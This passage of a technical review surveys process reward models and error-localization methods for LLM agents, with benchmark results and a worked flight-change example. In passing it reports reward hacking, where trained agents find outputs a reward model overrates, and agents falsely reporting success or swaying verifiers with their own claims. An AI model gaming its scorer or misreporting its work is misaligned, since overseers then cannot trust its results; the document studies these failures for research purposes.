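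### The objection that rollouts measure the agent

The Qwen team pointed out that rollout labels depend on which model does the rollouts. A more careful agent might reread the fare rule before any cancellation and succeed in 7 of 8 rollouts after step 5, which would make the misreading look almost harmless.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven models with human labels from PRM800K and found that they agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. Stronger models did not produce better labels, as a general model with 32 billion parameters had an F1 (here the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for a mathematical model with 1.5 billion. The paper attributes this to capable models often correcting a wrong step on the way to the answer, which gives the step credit.

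How serious this is depends on how the PRM is used. An agent's own chance of recovery is useful to a harness that must decide whether to interrupt that agent, but it is noise for a PRM meant to check many different agents or to tell a developer what went wrong.

#### Training that expects noisy labels

Xie and colleagues reduce the noise in two stages. In the first, a language model reads every successful rollout and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step under test. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. In the flight-change example, the one success after step 5 would no longer count, the hard label would become 0, and the first error would move to step 5. On PRM800K, this stage raised the F1 of the labels by 3 to 16 points in most comparisons.

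The second stage trains a PRM on the corrected labels and compares its scores with them. Where the two differ by more than a set amount, the PRM's score replaces the label, and training starts again. On ProcessBench, the average F1 of a 7-billion-parameter PRM rose from 30.4 with raw rollout labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. This is a large gain, but the final score is still well below the Qwen team's 73.5. The benefit was smaller for choosing among eight answers, where the final PRM reached 75.9% and a plain majority vote reached 75.8%.

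The second stage assumes that when a label and the PRM strongly disagree, the label is more often wrong, which holds only if most labels are already right. The first stage is a partial concession to the critics, because it counts a run as a failure even when the agent rereads the rule in time and so does what its operator wants. The label then reflects the step's correctness more and the chance of success less. The method improves rollouts as a source of right-or-wrong labels, but it doesn't defend predicting the chance of success as a goal in its own right.

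#### Advantage instead of value

The other reply changes the quantity. In reinforcement learning, V(s) is the expected return from state s, Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a there, and the difference is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If only the final outcome earns a reward and the action has a predictable result, the advantage equals the Δ defined above. A raw value mixes the quality of a step with the difficulty of the situation. Steps 7 to 10 of the flight change all have a value of zero, which makes them look like mistakes, but their advantage is also zero because the ticket was already gone.

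Measuring the change in the chance of success, rather than the chance itself, also removes part of the dependence on the agent. If one agent's chance of success falls from 5 in 8 to 1 in 8 at step 5, and a better agent's falls from 8 in 8 to 4 in 8, the change is the same 0.5 for both. Some dependence remains, because a careful agent that still succeeds 7 times in 8 after the step would show a much smaller fall.

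*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) discusses the same choice between absolute values and advantages for training. PRMs usually learn absolute values, although they are used to rank alternative actions. Advantages often vary less, which makes learning more stable. Both give the same ranking of alternatives at the same point, because the same V(s) is subtracted from each to get its advantage. But finding the worst step in a trajectory requires comparing steps taken in different situations, and the two can then give different rankings.

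### Learning the forecast from whole runs

Two methods from 2025 share the name AgentPRM, and both avoid running fresh rollouts from every prefix.

In Choudhury's version, an agent attempts each training task many times from the start. Each pair of state and action, where a state is the history so far, gets a target equal to the average return of all runs that passed through it. If 20 runs search the same shelf after the same history and 12 succeed, that search gets about 0.6, before a discount for longer runs. A PRM learns to predict these targets, the agent trains against the PRM, and the cycle repeats with new runs. The approach relies on histories that recur. If only one run passes through a history, the target is that run's own outcome and provides no more information than an outcome score.

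Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores with short commands and at most 30 actions. Over three training cycles of 10,000 runs each, the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter agent rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. Sampling 16 candidate actions at every turn and executing the highest-scoring one raised it to 91.0%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 65.7% without such training.

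The PRM was less reliable as a training target. In one experiment, success peaked at 82% and then fell to 70% with further training, while the PRM's scores kept rising. The agent had found actions that the PRM overrated. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data to see whether disagreement among them could serve as a warning, but all their scores rose together.

The second method, in *AgentPRM* (2025), trains a model to predict both a step's promise, meaning its expected return, and its progress, meaning its advantage. It uses temporal-difference learning, in which the target for one prefix comes from the model's own estimate one step later, so a single run supplies a target for every step. Generalized advantage estimation then combines the changes that follow a step, with a weight λ that shrinks them the further away they are:

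A_t = Δ_t + λΔ_{t+1} + λ²Δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0.95 and the rollout values from the flight change, step 5 gets −0.50 + 0.95 × (−0.125) ≈ −0.62. Step 4 then gets 0.95 × (−0.62) ≈ −0.59, even if it did not change the chance of success. Over many runs, successes that follow similar harmless searches offset this negative score, so the model can still learn that such steps are fine. In a single run, though, the formula alone gives the mistake and the step before it nearly the same score.

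*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) retrained this second AgentPRM on 8,000 runs in WebShop, a simulated online shop. When used to choose among eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, it reached a success rate of 33%, compared with 31% for the average attempt. ThinkPRM with 14 billion parameters, which is twice the size and was trained only on mathematics, reached 35%. Differences of two tasks in 100 prove little, but they don't suggest that training on WebShop gave a large advantage.

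### A checklist in place of rollouts

Web-Shepherd measures progress without estimating a probability of success. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) built it for agents that use websites, where some actions are irreversible and the harness needs a score before each action.

The model first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals, typically three to five. For the flight change these might be: find the reservation, find a Thursday flight, change the date, confirm. For each candidate action, the model writes a short assessment and then judges every item as "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". With L items, the score is

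r = (1/L) Σ [ P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress) ]

If the first two items are done and the others haven't been started, the score is 0.5. The subgoals are deliberately coarse, so that an agent can reach them by different routes, but this can hide a mistake like the one in step 5. If an item only mentions changing the date, the plan to cancel could count as work in progress. Requiring the ticket to stay valid would make the mistake visible.

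To create the training data, people wrote requests and demonstrated how to carry them out, and GPT-4o wrote checklists from the demonstrations. Other agents supplied alternative actions as negative examples, giving about 40,000 pairs in all. In one test, the model had to pick the demonstrated action out of five at each step. The 8-billion-parameter version got every step right in 85% of tasks from the WebArena benchmark and in 51% to 61% of tasks on three sets from another benchmark, Mind2Web. GPT-4o, given the same checklists, did so in 15% of tasks on WebArena and 5% to 12% on Mind2Web. The test counts only the demonstrated action as correct, though some of the alternatives may have been reasonable. It also measures how well a model chooses the next action, not how well it locates a past error.

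The scores also helped agents finish tasks. When GPT-4o mini searched over possible actions on a smaller version of WebArena, it completed 34.5% of tasks with Web-Shepherd as the scorer. That was 10.9 points more than with GPT-4o mini scoring its own actions, at a tenth of the cost.

### Letting a judge choose where to run rollouts

If rollouts are reliable but take a lot of compute, and a language model's judgment is fallible but takes little, the model can be used to choose where to run rollouts. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) do this in ProVer, the training method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

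It builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the agent makes a group of attempts at the same task. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and applies the result to everything the agent wrote in that attempt, good steps and bad alike. ProVer adds credit for one stretch of a successful attempt:

1. A judge compares a successful attempt with the failed ones in its group, and proposes a segment of at most four turns that may explain the difference.
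2. The harness restores the state just before the segment and the state just after it, and the agent runs eight rollouts from each.
3. If the success rate is higher after the segment, the difference becomes extra credit for the text in that segment. Otherwise nothing changes.

Jung and colleagues tested ProVer on ALFWorld, WebShop and search-based question answering. The average score rose from 54.1% with plain GRPO to 59.4% with ProVer for a 2-billion-parameter agent, and from 60.1% to 64.4% for a 4-billion-parameter agent. Giving plain GRPO as many extra rollouts as ProVer, run as ordinary attempts, did not help at either size. In the 4-billion-parameter runs, ProVer generated only 2% to 17% more text than plain GRPO.

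The judge's choice of segments mattered. On the search task, the rollouts showed an improvement for 62.5% of the segments proposed by the default judge, but for only 19.5% of randomly chosen ones, even though the random segments were about twice as long. Agents trained with random segments also did worse on all three tasks. But with so few rollouts, a positive difference is weak evidence that a segment helped. If a segment changes nothing and the chance of success is one half before and after it, the estimate is still positive 40% of the time. Because ProVer keeps only the positive estimates, the credit it gives is too high on average.

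ProVer looks for helpful segments in successful trajectories. Having a judge pick out a step and then testing it would also work for finding errors in failed trajectories, though Jung and colleagues did not try this. If a judge suspected step 5 of the flight change, testing the prefixes on either side of it would take 8 × 6 + 8 × 5 = 88 agent steps instead of 360. If the judge were wrong, the chance of success would not fall between the two prefixes.

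### Progress advantage

Oh and colleagues get an advantage for each step without labels, rollouts or a separately trained PRM. Most current language models go through reinforcement learning late in their development. A typical objective rewards good results and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage:

maximize E[ Σ r(s, a) − β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) ]

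Here π(a|s) is the model's probability for the next token a after the text s, π_ref(a|s) is the reference model's probability for the same token, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Intuitively, if training has made an action more likely, that action tended to lead to success. Oh and colleagues prove that this link is exact under this objective.

#### The derivation

Let V(s) be the best achievable value of the objective from state s onwards. The value of taking action a first is then

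Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

where the expectation covers whatever the environment may return. In each state, the best model maximizes

Σ_a π(a|s) [ Q(s, a) − β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) ]

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier gives

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( Q(s, a)/β ) / Z(s)

in which Z(s) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

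β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = Q(s, a) − β log Z(s)

Putting this back into the expression for the maximum cancels Q and leaves V(s) = β log Z(s). Therefore

β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

Oh and colleagues call this log-probability ratio the progress advantage. Earlier work had used the same ratio to recover the reward r, but that works only when the action fully determines the next state, and an agent can't know how a customer or a database will respond. The advantage avoids this problem because Q already averages over the possible responses.

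Suppose that at step 6 the reference model gives "cancel the booking" a probability of 0.40 and the trained model gives it 0.10, while "change the date for a fee" rises from 0.30 to 0.60. The progress advantages are β log(0.25) = −1.39β and β log(2) = +0.69β. The factor β doesn't affect the ranking, so its value isn't needed. A real action consists of many tokens, so the scorer has to combine their ratios by taking the sum, the mean or an extreme value.

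#### What the proof assumes

The trained model must be the optimum of the objective, and the reference model must be the one used in training and must give every action some probability. Developers rarely publish enough to check either condition. In most cases, Oh and colleagues had to use the public base model as the reference, although the real one may have been an unpublished intermediate version. The advantage is also defined by the rewards used in training, which may not match an airline's fare rules. It describes what the best model could still achieve from a given point, whereas rollouts measure what the present agent achieves.

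Many training methods clip the size of each update instead of using an explicit penalty. For these methods, Oh and colleagues show that if the ratio stays close to 1 everywhere, the trained model stays close to the reference. This is weaker than showing that the log ratio equals the advantage, because a model can stay close to its reference even when the two differ.

A controlled test used a small model trained for the purpose on two puzzle games, so the true reference was known. In Sokoban, where moves have predictable results, the progress advantage computed with the true reference picked a successful run out of 128 for all 64 starting positions. With the public base model as a stand-in for that reference, it beat random choice by only 4.1 points. In FrozenLake, where moves sometimes have unintended results, both references gave a similar improvement over random choice, but both selected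 far from perfectly.

#### Choosing among eight attempts

The main test covers four agent benchmarks: BFCL for sequences of tool calls, WebShop, AgentDojo for office and banking tasks, and the airline part of τ²-Bench. The table shows percentage success rates for Qwen3.5-9B. The single attempt uses no random sampling, and the last column shows how often at least one of the eight attempts succeeded.

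| Benchmark | Average of eight | Single attempt | Progress advantage | Any of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 38.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| WebShop | 26.4 | 21.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| AgentDojo | 89.0 | 94.8 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| τ²-Bench airline | 64.8 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Average | 54.7 | 54.6 | 62.1 | 67.5 |

The best competing scorer averaged 55.8%. For the smaller Gemma 4 model, the progress advantage averaged 38.8% and the best competitor 33.6%. Most of the gain comes from WebShop and the airline tasks. On BFCL, choosing among eight sampled attempts did no better than making one attempt without random sampling, and on AgentDojo it did worse.

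These figures are also somewhat optimistic because Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining token scores into step scores and step scores into a trajectory score, and reported the best one for each setting. With a single fixed rule, the progress advantage's average rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44, which was still the best among eight methods.

Oh and colleagues also used the scores to predict whether a run would succeed. They judged the predictions by the chance that a random successful run scores higher than a random failed one. On the airline tasks, this chance was between 0.72 and 0.87 for four agents, and higher than with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge for three of them. On the retail tasks, Sonnet was better for three of the four. There are only 50 airline tasks and the confidence intervals are wide, so they do not claim a statistically significant improvement in general.

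#### Locating errors

The test for locating errors was Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems in which the decisive error is marked. The predicted error is the step with the lowest score. Picking the exact step was hard for every method. On the hand-built agent systems in the set, the progress advantage, with no training for the task, did nearly as well as AgenTracer, a model trained to find such errors. For the Gemma model, averaging over the most likely tokens at each position sometimes located errors better than using the exact ratio.

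The method takes little compute compared with rollouts, because each of the two models processes the finished trajectory only once. It requires access to both models' weights, which rules out most commercial models. Choosing the lowest-scoring step also marks an error in every run, even a flawless one, so the method works only on attempts already known to have failed.

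## The view that only the whole trajectory should be scored

A program can check whether the flight change succeeded by looking for a Thursday booking in the airline's database. The check doesn't require detecting that the agent misread the fare rule at step 5, and the agent's false report at step 10 can't affect the result. Researchers who score only whole trajectories use checks like this one. Their harness runs the agent several times and keeps the best attempt, without locating the errors in the others.

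### The case for a single score

Outcome labels need little human work. Once a task has a checker, the checker can label any number of attempts, whereas PRM800K took 800,000 human judgments of single steps. Setting up the checkers takes some human work, but only once. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 2,438 programming tasks with tests and needed about 200 hours of human work to get the software and its tests running, or roughly five minutes per task.

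A single score also gives full credit for recoveries, such as the wrongly guessed column names that mathematical PRMs often scored as fatal mistakes.

Scoring the whole trajectory also avoids the need to define a step. One agent may edit a file and run the tests in a single turn, while another takes five turns to do the same work. Their step labels would be hard to compare, so it is easier to compare the agents by outcome.

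When only the whole trajectory is scored, a harness can restart a failed run but has no basis for choosing which checkpoint to restart from.

### An outcome verifier for software repairs

Each task in SWE-Gym comes from a problem that somebody reported in a real software project. It includes the code from that time and tests that a correct fix must pass. On a new problem nobody has written those tests yet, so a harness needs another way to choose among attempts. Pan and colleagues therefore trained an ORM to predict whether an attempt would pass:

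1. Agents attempted the tasks, and the tests labelled each trajectory. The researchers took 443 successes by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 875 by the smaller agent that the verifier would later judge. They added equal numbers of failures, for a total of 2,636 trajectories.
2. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to read the task and the trajectory and to answer with one token, YES or NO.
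3. On a new trajectory, they turned the probabilities of the two tokens into a score:

r = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO 0.2, the score is 0.75. The harness computes this for every attempt and keeps the highest.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such repairs, the agent solved 20.6% of tasks in one attempt. Using the verifier to choose among eight attempts raised this to 29.8%, and choosing among 16 raised it to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 was correct on 42.8% of tasks, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain. A verifier trained only on attempts by GPT-4o and Claude levelled off at around 22%, which suggests that the verifier needs training on the typical failures of the agent it will judge.

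Another option is to write new tests for each problem. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to write ten tests per problem and compared it with a YES/NO verifier like the one above. With up to 26 attempts per task, each method alone levelled off at 42–43%, but the two together reached 51%. The tests often failed to separate good repairs from bad ones. The learned verifier did this better, but what the agent wrote about its work could influence the verifier's output more than the repair itself. This weakness is serious because of how often Zhao and colleagues found agents faking success. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which tests reflect how the code behaves but need a working environment for every task.

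*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) applied the YES/NO recipe to stronger agents. Choosing among 32 attempts raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. Much of the gain depended on the verifier's ability to read long trajectories. Raising its context limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens increased the share of trajectories it could score from 12.5% to 100%, and the success rate from 67.4% to 74.4%.

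Before retrying, a harness must decide whether an attempt has failed. This is harder than picking the best of 32 attempts because it needs a score threshold that works across tasks. Shum and colleagues trained two early verifiers that improved selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but one was much better at separating successes from failures in general. Even their final model scored a random successful attempt by Qwen3-Coder-Max above a random failed one only 77% of the time.

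### DeepSeek's three objections to PRMs

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing a reasoning model and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three reasons. Fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Intermediate steps are also hard to check for correctness, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more computation and complicates training.

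Defining a step is mostly not a problem when the aim is to retry an agent's task, because the harness already divides the work into turns and can return only to saved checkpoints. A turn may contain more than one decision. In step 5, for example, the agent misreads the rule and also saves a plan, but the harness would return to the same checkpoint for either.

Judging whether a step is correct is just as hard when choosing where to retry from as it is in training, and a mistake can make the harness return to the wrong checkpoint.

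Reward hacking is mainly a training problem, because training keeps changing the agent in whatever way raises the score, as happened in Choudhury's experiment. A verifier that only picks a checkpoint doesn't change the agent. Choosing among many attempts creates a milder form of the problem, because each additional attempt gives the verifier another chance to overrate a failure. Shum and colleagues found that verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories could give worse results as the number of attempts grew.

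DeepSeek's researchers similarly limit their objections to PRMs. They write that PRMs are good at reranking finished answers and can help guide a search, but that the benefit was small compared with the added computation in large-scale training. They also rejected learned ORMs for reasoning tasks, again because of reward hacking, and relied on rules such as comparing the final answer with a known one. Their experience therefore supports checking results with a program, but doesn't support choosing a learned ORM over a PRM.

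Later evidence on training with learned outcome scores is mixed. When Shum and colleagues added their verifier's score to the test result as a reward, the trained agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% when trained on test results alone. But an agent rewarded by a verifier whose scores did not match real success rates solved 15% of a set of command-line tasks, half as many as the agent trained on test results.

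### Recovering step scores from outcome labels

Outcome labels can also be used to train a model that scores steps, most simply by giving every prefix the label of the run it came from. *FreePRM* (2025) describes one such method, OVM, which learns from the correctness of final answers to predict the value of an unfinished solution. Like Choudhury's PRM, such a model learns the chance of success without fresh rollouts, but it doesn't learn which step was wrong.

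*The Weakest Link Tells It All* aims at the wrong step itself. The method assumes that a trajectory succeeds only if every step is right and fails if any step is wrong. Let y_t be 1 if the prefix ending at step t contains an error and 0 if it doesn't (so 1 now means wrong). The label of the whole trajectory is then

y = max(y₁, …, y_T)

Only the trajectory as a whole has a label, y. Learning from labels like this is called multiple instance learning. A similar case is a medical scan labelled as containing a tumour, without the tumour's location. The model gives each prefix an error probability p_t, a formula combines these into one prediction P for the trajectory, and training compares P with y.

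The obvious formula, taking the highest p_t, failed because the model learned to score every prefix except the last near zero. The last prefix is the whole trajectory, so judging it alone was enough to get y right, and the model had become an ORM.

#### A weighted sum instead of the maximum

The researchers replaced the maximum with a weighted sum that gives higher scores more weight:

P = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α)

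The loss is cross-entropy, −log P for a failed trajectory and −log(1 − P) for a successful one. P approaches the maximum when α is small and the plain average when α is large. The table shows three ways of scoring the failed flight change, with α = 1.

| Scores | Maximum | Weighted sum P | Loss with weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for steps 1–9, 1 for step 10 | 1 | 0.23 | 1.46 |
| 0 for steps 1–4, 1 for steps 5–10 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
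| 1 for all steps | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The maximum cannot distinguish the three. The weighted sum penalizes a model that gives no high score until step 10, but on this trajectory alone, a model would do best by giving step 1 a high score. Successful runs prevent this because they also begin by looking up the customer and the reservation, and any high score on a successful run raises the loss. To do well on both kinds of run, the model has to find where failed runs start to differ from successful ones.

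*The Weakest Link Tells It All* proves that, for a small enough α, only the true prefix labels minimize the expected loss. The proof requires that correct prefixes are not overwhelmingly more common in failed trajectories than in successful ones. This condition could fail on hard agent tasks. If an agent never completes a task, its correct opening steps occur only in failures, and the reward model can label them correct only if its training data includes similar steps from successful trajectories.

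In practice, the researchers also treat the weights w_t as constants when they update the model. Otherwise, a wrong early guess about the error's position would get more weight and reinforce itself.

#### How well it finds first errors

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the Math-Shepherd solutions, using only the correctness of the final answers. These are its results on ProcessBench:

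| Part | First errors located | Clean solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easiest) | 51.2% | 91.7% | 65.7 |
| MATH | 33.4% | 90.6% | 48.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.4% | 86.1% | 26.2 |
| Omni-MATH (hardest) | 11.3% | 84.6% | 19.9 |

The average F1 of 40.2 is well above the 27.8 that the same base model reached with Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. So the method extracts more from the final answers than rollouts did, and it needs no rollouts. It still misses nearly nine in ten first errors on the hardest problems. The Qwen team's PRM trained on human labels located more than twice as many of those errors, though it was trained on different solutions.

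The method also isn't quite free of step labels. The researchers chose α = 1 because it gave the best F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, where people had marked the first errors. In other experiments the best values were 0.2 and 0.03. Anyone who applied the method to agents would probably need some trajectories with labelled errors to set α.

#### Faulty trajectories with a "correct" label

A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, which violates the assumption. To test how much this matters, the researchers took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of them faulty. They labeled a solution "correct" only if the human step labels showed no errors, then discarded the step labels. They then replaced 5% to 20% of the correct solutions with faulty ones labeled "correct".

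| Share replaced | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 64.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 62.0 |

A loss of 2.4 points at 20% is small, but the starting score of 64.3 depends on people having read the solutions step by step, and final answers alone would not give such clean labels. The experiment also covers only faulty work that passes as correct. With agents, correct work can also be marked as faulty. Shum and colleagues note that tests from real projects can be too specific or unrelated to the reported problem, and such tests would fail a correct fix.

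#### Two related methods

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains an ORM whose score for a whole response is the log-probability ratio from the previous section. The probability of a response is a product over steps, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per step, and each term serves as that step's score. Unlike Oh and colleagues' method, this one learns the ratio from outcome labels. A drawback is that a failure lowers the terms for all steps equally, including the correct ones. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports an average F1 of 32.5 for this method on the Math-Shepherd solutions. In the original paper, adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the method further, possibly because those labels are noisy.

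Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, have the model estimate h_t, the probability that step t is the first to make a correct answer unreachable. The chance of success is then the product of all the terms (1 − h_t). Training raises this product for successful solutions and lowers it for failed ones. A single failure doesn't show which step was the first error, since h = 0.9 at step 5 alone gives the same chance of success, 0.1, as h = 0.9 at step 10 alone. The researchers therefore add a loss term that rewards the model for finding the labelled first error, so the method needs step labels as well as outcomes.

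### When the agent recovers

The weakest-link assumption fits the original flight change. Every prefix from step 5 onwards contains the misreading, and the run fails. If agents that misread the rule usually then cancel the ticket, failed runs start to differ from successful ones at step 5, and a model trained on outcomes should place the error there.

Suppose instead that the agent misreads the rule at step 5, rereads it at step 6, deletes its note and changes the date for a fee. An ordinary outcome verifier can easily mark this run as a success, because the customer has the Thursday flight. But the weakest-link assumption treats every step in a successful run as correct. Training on this run therefore lowers the error score for the misreading, while training on the original run raises it. If agents catch the misreading most of the time, the model will probably learn to accept step 5 and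 put the first error at the cancellation. Its scores would then depend on how well the agent recovers, as rollout labels do.

This mislabeling is likely to be common. In the harshest noise test, about 3,000 of 18,000 faulty solutions, or one in six, were labeled "correct". Among the agent runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, nearly a third of those with a mistake still succeeded, so they would be labeled "correct" too. The mislabeling may mostly affect mistakes that trigger an error message, since agents can notice and repair those more easily. Silent mistakes like the misread rule should more often end in failure, so their labels should be accurate more often.

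An agent can also recover from one mistake and fail because of another, as in the twelve-step run where the agent goes wrong at step 4, recovers at step 7, and makes the mistake that fails the task at step 10. By the weakest-link definition, every prefix that includes step 4 is faulty, so a verifier that has learned this definition perfectly reports step 4. A harness that returns to that step discards the recovery along with the five steps around it.

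*The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes but does not test a way to score reasoning that corrects itself. Before scoring a prefix, one would remove the conclusions the model has withdrawn and keep only those still in use. A step that lowers the error probability would then count as a repair. This makes sense for a written proof, where a withdrawn claim has no further effect. But if an agent cancels a customer's ticket and then admits the mistake, removing the cancellation from the record would make the run look sound even though the customer still has no ticket.

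## The view that the error is best found by reading the finished trajectory

At step 7 of the flight change, the booking system returns "no credit on file". That message gives a reader reason to check where the agent got the idea of a credit, which was in step 5. A verifier that has read only as far as step 5 lacks this clue and has to notice that the agent's conclusion contradicts the fare rule before anything seems to have gone wrong.

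Researchers who read the finished trajectory think such clues are worth waiting for. Some mistakes leave no trace when the agent makes them. In the coding run where the agent failed to change folders, the command printed nothing and the evidence came 21 steps later. Later steps can also show that a step that looked bad was not an error. *GPRM* describes "aha-moments", odd-looking detours that turn out to be necessary. A verifier without the later steps may report such a detour as the first error.

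The finished record also shows which mistakes mattered. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRAJDEBUG* that a failed trajectory often contains several mistakes, some of which the agent repairs and some of which do no harm. Their method traces whether the agent resolved each mistake and how that mistake affected the end of the run. In the twelve-step run from the previous section, the method should pass over the repaired mistake at step 4 and identify the one at step 10 that caused the task to fail.

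### Three ways to prompt a language model

The simplest method is to give a language model the log and ask it which step was faulty. Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who defined the decisive error, tested three ways of doing this.

The model can read the whole log in a single request and name the step where the error occurred. This gives it all the evidence, but the evidence may be spread over a very long text. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, write that the model tends to mistake harmless exploration for an error, concentrate on the final answer, or overlook an early unsupported claim.

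In the step-by-step procedure, the model sees the log one step at a time and decides whether the newest step is the mistake. It therefore judges step 5 without the benefit of having seen step 7. The procedure also takes many requests, and a false alarm at step 4 would end the search.

Binary search repeatedly halves the log, as OmegaPRM does, but uses the model's judgment instead of rollouts to decide which half contains the error. To reach step 5 of the flight change, the model must choose correctly three times, narrowing the log to steps 1–5, then steps 4–5, then step 5. If each choice is right 80% of the time, it succeeds in 51% of cases. A log of 128 steps takes seven choices, and the rate drops to 21%. The model also can't recover from an early wrong choice, because it never returns to the discarded half.

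*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* compares the procedures on the two parts of Who&When, one with short logs of at most ten turns and the other with long logs that average 52 turns. The table gives localization accuracy in per cent, and the time per log with the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Procedure | Qwen, short | Qwen, long | GPT-5, short | GPT-5, long | Seconds, short / long |
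|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.5 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 / 2.1 |
| Step by step | 10.6 | 16.1 | 24.3 | 18.4 | 2.0 / 3.6 |
| Binary search | 2.7 | 13.8 | 41.8 | 21.8 | 0.2 / 0.4 |

No procedure is best in every case. Binary search was the worst choice for Qwen on short logs and the best for GPT-5, so the model matters at least as much as the procedure. Newer models do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, by prompting them. The models located 43% to 52% of the errors in short logs and 25% to 39% in long ones.

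Models identify the agent responsible for a failure more accurately than the step where the error occurred. When GPT-4o read each long log all at once, it named the responsible agent in 60% of the logs but the right step in only 7%. Identifying the agent may be useful for debugging a team of agents, but a harness that has to choose a checkpoint needs the step.

### Symptoms that look worse than the cause

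*AgentTrace* (2026) examines 173 mistakes by a prompted model. The model named the step where the error became visible in 47% of them, even though its instructions asked for the earliest step that caused the error, with "earliest" in capital letters.

This is the downstream contamination mentioned earlier, and the flight change example shows how it arises. Step 5 contains a confident plan and the reply "Note saved". Steps 7, 8 and 9 each look worse because they contain three error messages and two changes of approach between them, but the false belief behind them comes from step 5.

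*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* describes a real case in which an agent had to find a command shown in a video. The agent wrote code that looped over the results of a web search, but the search function had returned nothing, so the program crashed. When each step was judged separately, the crash report looked more suspicious than the code that caused it. The verifier has to identify which earlier step caused the later trouble, rather than blame earlier steps in general, since most of them are fine.

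### SOAP: passing the evidence backwards

Zheng and colleagues found that a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads, may contain better information about the faulty step than its answer does. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the hidden state at the end of each step in labelled failures. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe located 47.6% of the errors in short logs, while the best of three prompting methods located 14.3%. The researchers then strengthened the link between the parts of the network whose attention tends to fall on the faulty step and the parts that write the answer, which raised the accuracy of the model's own answers to 30.2%.

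A probe needs labelled steps for training. SOAP, the method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, also uses hidden states but computes its scores from failed runs in which nobody has marked the error:

1. An open-weight model reads the task and the trajectory up to step t. The average of its hidden states over the text of step t becomes a vector v_t.
2. The researchers collect these vectors from many failed runs and use singular value decomposition, a standard technique of linear algebra, to find their main directions. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so these directions mainly describe ordinary behaviour.
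3. They choose a band C of the directions and measure how strongly a new step's vector points along them. Steps that do so weakly get a high base score:

q(v_t) = (1/|C|) Σ_{c∈C} ⟨v_t, V_c⟩²

S_t = 1 / (q(v_t) + ε)

Here V_c is one of the chosen directions, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. So far the method uses no hindsight, because v_t depends only on the prefix. The later steps come in through attention, the weights with which a model draws on earlier text while it reads later text. Let w_{i,t} be the share of step t's attention to earlier steps that goes to step i. Then

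B_i = Σ_{t>i} w_{i,t} S_t / Σ_{t>i} w_{i,t}

final score of step i = S_i + γB_i

B_i is the average base score of the later steps that draw on step i, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that average counts. The next table applies the formula to the flight change, using invented base scores and γ = 0.6. For simplicity, each later step draws on only one earlier step.

| Step | Base score | Later steps that draw on it | B | Final score |
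|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 6, 7, 9 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.70 | none | 0 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.80 | none | 0 | 0.80 |
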